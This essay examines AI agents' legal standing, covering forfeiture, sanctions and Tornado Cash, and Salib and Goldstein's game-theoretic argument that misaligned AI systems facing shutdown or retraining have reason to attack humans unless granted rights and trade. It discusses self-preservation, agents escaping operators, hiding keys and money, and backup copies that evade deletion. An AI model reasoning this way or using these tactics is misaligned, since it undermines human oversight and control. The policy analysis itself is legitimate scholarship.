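### How a firm can fight back

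In January 2021 the US Defense Department put Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing would have required Americans to stop investing in it. Xiaomi sued about two weeks later. The department had based the listing largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry. In March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, suspended the ban because he found this evidence too weak, and in May the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

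Xiaomi could sue, although it was foreign, because American law lets a company ask a court to review a government decision that harms it. An AI agent in the same position could not sue. Its operator could, if the decision harmed the operator's own business, but an agent without an operator would have no way to challenge a mistaken decision in court.

| What the state does | A firm | An AI agent without legal standing |
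|---|---|---|
| Imposes a fine | pays from its own assets and can appeal | cannot be fined, though its operator or front can |
| Withdraws a licence | loses business and can ask for a review | has no licence of its own to lose |
| Imposes sanctions | can sue to get off the list | needs a person or company with a reason to sue |
| Seizes money | can claim the money in court | needs someone else to claim it |
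| Shuts it down | has owners, creditors and staff who can object | stops when a host cuts the power, but copies may continue elsewhere |

The state needs less evidence and less time to act against the agent than against a firm, and it learns less about its own errors. A firm that expects a fair hearing can wait for one, but an agent that knows it won't get one is better off hiding or moving its money at the first sign of trouble.

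### Civil forfeiture and the Prince Group bitcoin

American prosecutors can take property without convicting anyone of a crime. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself:

1. The government files a complaint against the property and explains why the law allows it to keep it, for example because the property is the proceeds of fraud.
2. It gives public notice, and anyone with an interest in the property can file a claim before a deadline.
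3. Each claimant has to describe that interest under penalty of perjury. The government can reply that the claimant lacks standing in the narrow courtroom sense.
4. If a valid claim remains, the government has to prove that the property is more likely than not forfeitable. If nobody files one, it can win by default.

The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), filed on 14 October 2025, names "approximately 127,271 Bitcoin" as the defendants. The government alleges that the coins came from fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. The department valued them at about $15 billion at the time. Cioffi (2026), in *Byteing Back*, calls this the department's largest civil forfeiture action. The case continued after Cambodia sent Chen to China, because the coins were already in American custody.

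Chen has had trouble getting the court to hear him. In March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case and to make the government explain how it had obtained the coins. Prosecutors replied that he lacked standing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. Victims of the September 11 attacks who hold judgments against Iran for more than $671 million also claim the coins, arguing that they came from a mining business with Iranian links, as Protos' *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool* reports. Prosecutors call the alleged link tenuous.

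Suppose the government brought such a case against $100,000 in bitcoin that an AI agent had earned by translating documents. The agent could not file a claim, even if the government had confused the agent's wallet with a thief's. A front could file one but would have to swear to an interest in the coins. If the front admitted to holding them for a program, the court would probably reject the claim, because American courts often refuse claimants who own property only in name. If the front claimed to be the true owner and won, it would have a court judgment that the coins belonged to it.

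A company can contest a seizure in court. In a separate case, the government seized $225 million in cryptocurrency that it linked to a scam compound in the Philippines. Hindustan Times' *They Lost Their Money to Scammers* reports that American agents often seize suspicious funds without knowing who controls them. Infiniweb Technology, an online gaming company, claimed in court that it owned the wallets and denied any part in the scam. By August 2026 the Justice Department was close to a settlement in the case. Whether or not Infiniweb's account is true, the company could make the government respond to it.

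The agent's customers could lose money as well. In a British case over more than 61,000 bitcoin from a Chinese investment fraud, a High Court judge held that the investors must show that they own part of the coins, not just that the fraudsters owe them money, according to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026). If a state seized an AI agent's wallet, a customer who had paid the agent in advance would probably face the same difficulty, and would have no company to sue for the debt.

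However, forfeiture does not give the state the private key, which it needs to move bitcoin. The journalists' consortium ICIJ lists how and when the United States obtained the Prince Group coins among the basic open questions in the case. If an agent keeps its key on a server that investigators have not found, the state cannot enforce a judgment against its bitcoin until they do. If the agent holds a stablecoin instead, the state can ask the issuer to freeze the tokens.

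### Tornado Cash and property that nobody owns

Forfeiture is easier when no owner appears, but some other laws apply only to property that has an owner. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw them to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it.

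Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court had to decide whether the contracts were "property" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up the power to change the main contracts, through a procedure involving more than 1,000 volunteers. Since then, nobody had been able to alter them, switch them off or stop others from using them. The court held that property must be capable of being owned, and that these contracts were not. It left updating the law to Congress.

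The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, and a district court then barred the department from enforcing the old designation. Tornado Cash's contracts still run, but the government had more success against the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which can carry a prison sentence. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

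The ruling applies less readily to an AI agent, which needs a machine that somebody owns and can turn off, than to a contract that thousands of computers run at once. An agent's coins can also have an owner, because whoever has the key can keep others from spending them. But if the agent has no operator, the Treasury might be unable to show a court which foreign person has an interest in those coins. No court is known to have decided this. The government could avoid the problem by using forfeiture, which requires a link to a crime but no known owner.

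### Why Salib and Goldstein expect conflict

If a state has trouble reaching an AI system, it could offer the system something instead. Salib and Goldstein, who proposed the enforceable AI contracts discussed earlier, make the most detailed argument for such offers. They consider future systems of roughly human ability that pursue goals people do not share. Such a system might defeat humans in a conflict but could not count on it.

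Under present law, the company that owns the system can delete or retrain it at will. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The police would help the company if the system resisted. The system therefore has a reason to disable humans before they disable it. Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game between two players, with the AI's payoff first in each cell:

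| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. If humans ignore the AI, its payoff is 3,000 for ignoring them and 5,000 for attacking. If humans attack, its payoff is zero for ignoring them and 1,000 for attacking. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Neither side stops at a limited attack, because the survivor might recover and strike back.

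The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can take the other side's resources, that striking first helps, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. If mutual attack were worse than surrender, for example, each side would attack only if it expected the other to give in. They also model humanity as a single player, while a real AI system would deal with an owner, several governments and many customers who want different things.

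Threatening the AI with punishment does not solve the problem, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A simple right not to be deleted does not solve it either. Suppose such a right transfers x points to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it. The AI obeys if x is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone if they still get more than 3,000. With 5,000 points to divide, a transfer of 1,500 satisfies both. With only 3,999, no transfer could satisfy both, since giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000. Honouring the right also makes humans poorer, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will do so.

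### Repeated trade under enforceable contracts

Trade can make both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for compute to use for its own purposes. Contract rights let each side enforce such deals, property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue over injuries stops people from extracting better terms by threatening to damage it.

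In one model, each side gains 3 points per trade, and the two can keep trading until one attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than a successful attack would have brought. Each therefore has a selfish reason to leave the other alone.

The model leaves out the discount factor δ. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic for some values of δ. A gain of 3 points per round is worth 3/(1−δ) today, so trade beats a successful attack only if

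3/(1−δ) > 5,000

This requires δ to be above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, trade is worth at most 300 points, however long it lasts, and attacking is better. If the two sides trade daily, δ = 0.9994 means that they value a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today, which is quite patient. They could be less patient if each round brought more than 3 points, and billions of contracts might bring far more. Whether trade is better than attacking therefore depends on how much trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

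Even very valuable trade leaves room for a war that neither side wants. If an AI expects humans to attack, it still does better to attack first. Suppose each side chooses once, before trade starts, and lifelong trade is worth V points. If p is the chance that the other side will choose trade, trading is the better choice if

p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If V is barely above 5,000, each side has to be almost certain that the other intends peace. A 50% chance that it does is enough at V = 6,000, and about 17% is enough at V = 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting rights would help by publicly signalling that humans intend to trade.

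There is also evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence that trade can change the incentives of groups that already need each other, but weaker evidence about software that can copy itself. Extensive trade between European countries also did not prevent the First World War.

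### What an AI without rights has to lose

The case for giving AI systems rights rests largely on what an actor would lose by defying a state. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) say that AI systems without rights "have nothing to lose", so threats of punishment cannot deter them.

Suppose an AI values staying in operation at $1 million. If it obeys the law, there is a 95% chance that its owner will replace it this year. If it commits a crime, the chance of a shutdown rises to 99%. The crime therefore has an expected cost of 4% of $1 million, or $40,000, and is worth committing if it brings in $50,000. If an obedient AI faced only a 10% chance of replacement, the same crime would have an expected cost of $890,000.

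But the example also shows that an AI without rights can have a lot to lose. An agent without an operator might earn a steady income from translations without attracting police attention. Nobody plans to replace it, and it values being left alone even though it has no legal right to be, so it has good reason to avoid a crime that would make the police search for it. Salib and Goldstein's claim applies better to an AI whose owner is about to delete it.

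A state could informally give agents a reason to be harmless by tolerating harmless ones and pursuing dangerous ones. This would work only if agents believed that their behaviour affected how the state treated them. A state that announced it would delete every ownerless agent it found would remove that reason, much as an owner removes an AI's reason to obey by planning to replace it even if it does. The threat of deletion is also weaker if an agent has backup copies that would survive. If agents had rights, a state could instead take a company's bank account without finding every copy of the program that earned the money.

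Brakel doubts that penalties work on AI systems. He asks whether taking an AI's money is anything like fining a person, and whether switching it off is anything like prison. Nobody knows yet. Salib and Goldstein reply that a penalty can work without making an AI suffer, as long as the AI acts to avoid it. They cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, but those tests don't show that a model would obey a tax law to keep its savings.

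### Whether states would keep their promises

A right is worth little to an AI that expects the next government to abolish that right. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI legal status since 2022. A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from holding any legal rights or responsibilities, including the right to marry.

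Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship cannot vote in national elections either, yet most governments enforce their contracts and do not tax away everything they own. Expropriation would drive away business that benefits the host country. This is a good reply, but foreign companies are also protected by shareholders who can lobby and home governments that can retaliate, and an ownerless AI would have neither.

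Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants and seized their assets. Lenders could not recover money from an imprisoned merchant, so foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal. The damage to trade gave the state a reason to end the persecution, but the king and nobility could do little against the church. A government that wants to keep its word to AI systems may likewise fail to restrain a court, a regulator or a later parliament.

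### An AI that can do without trade

An AI that expects to defeat humans easily may see no reason to share with them. Salib and Goldstein exclude such systems from their main argument, and accept that giving AIs rights would not protect humans who had nothing left to sell. They think humans may have something to sell for longer than people expect because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

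Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour by designing medicines. It could inspect its laboratory in one hour, while a human inspector would need ten hours and charge $30 an hour. The AI gains $700 by hiring the human, even though it is ten times faster. But if it can rent a second machine for $50 and have a copy do the inspection, it will pay the human at most $50 for the whole job, or $5 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is possible as long as compute is scarce, but not that humans will earn enough to live on, or that the AI will value the trade more than their land and power stations.

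If both sides expected humans to become useless on a known date, the promise of further trade would stop deterring an attack before that date. In the model without discounting, the last 1,666 trades are together worth less than a successful attack. A side that sees this coming has a reason to attack before the other does. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore requires trade to have no foreseeable end. They also mention a cruder threat, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources an AI wants if the AI took over.

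### Wealth and responsibility

Harari objects that rights could make AI systems too powerful. Brakel quotes his warning that companies without humans could become the most successful in the world, lobbying politicians and taking people to court. The Hill's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems might quietly acquire property and contracts until they were an economic force people could not easily challenge. An AI that owned a country's ports would have a large stake in that country, but the government might be afraid to fine it.

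Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property if it bought weapons, ran influence campaigns or improved its own abilities without permission. They would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves, since copies could quickly outnumber humans. These limits answer much of Harari's objection, provided the state enforces them while the AI is still too weak to resist. A government that waited to enforce them until an AI owned the ports might by then depend on that AI for its courts, budget and voters' jobs.

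Brakel also expects companies to use AI personhood to escape responsibility. A firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would not take itself, and allow it to go bankrupt if something went wrong. Makers are currently responsible, and he wants them to remain so. A legislature could give an AI rights and still hold both the AI and its maker liable for the same harm. But companies that would profit from a liability shield have good reason to lobby for one, as the dispute over liability in Delaware's draft suggests.

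### Using the operator's stake

A state can influence an AI agent that has an operator without knowing what the agent wants. It can fine the operator, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers, and the operator can retrain the agent or turn it off. The operator, unlike the agent, also has a right to a hearing. Most of the argument for AI rights therefore concerns agents that have escaped their operators' control or might do so.

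The operator's stake may still be too small. Suppose an operator has $10 million in assets and its agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the operator can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard, even one that would remove the risk. A state can change this by requiring insurance or more capital, or by making the managers personally liable. These measures would give the operator a reason to prevent its agent from escaping its control, but they would not stop an agent that had already escaped.
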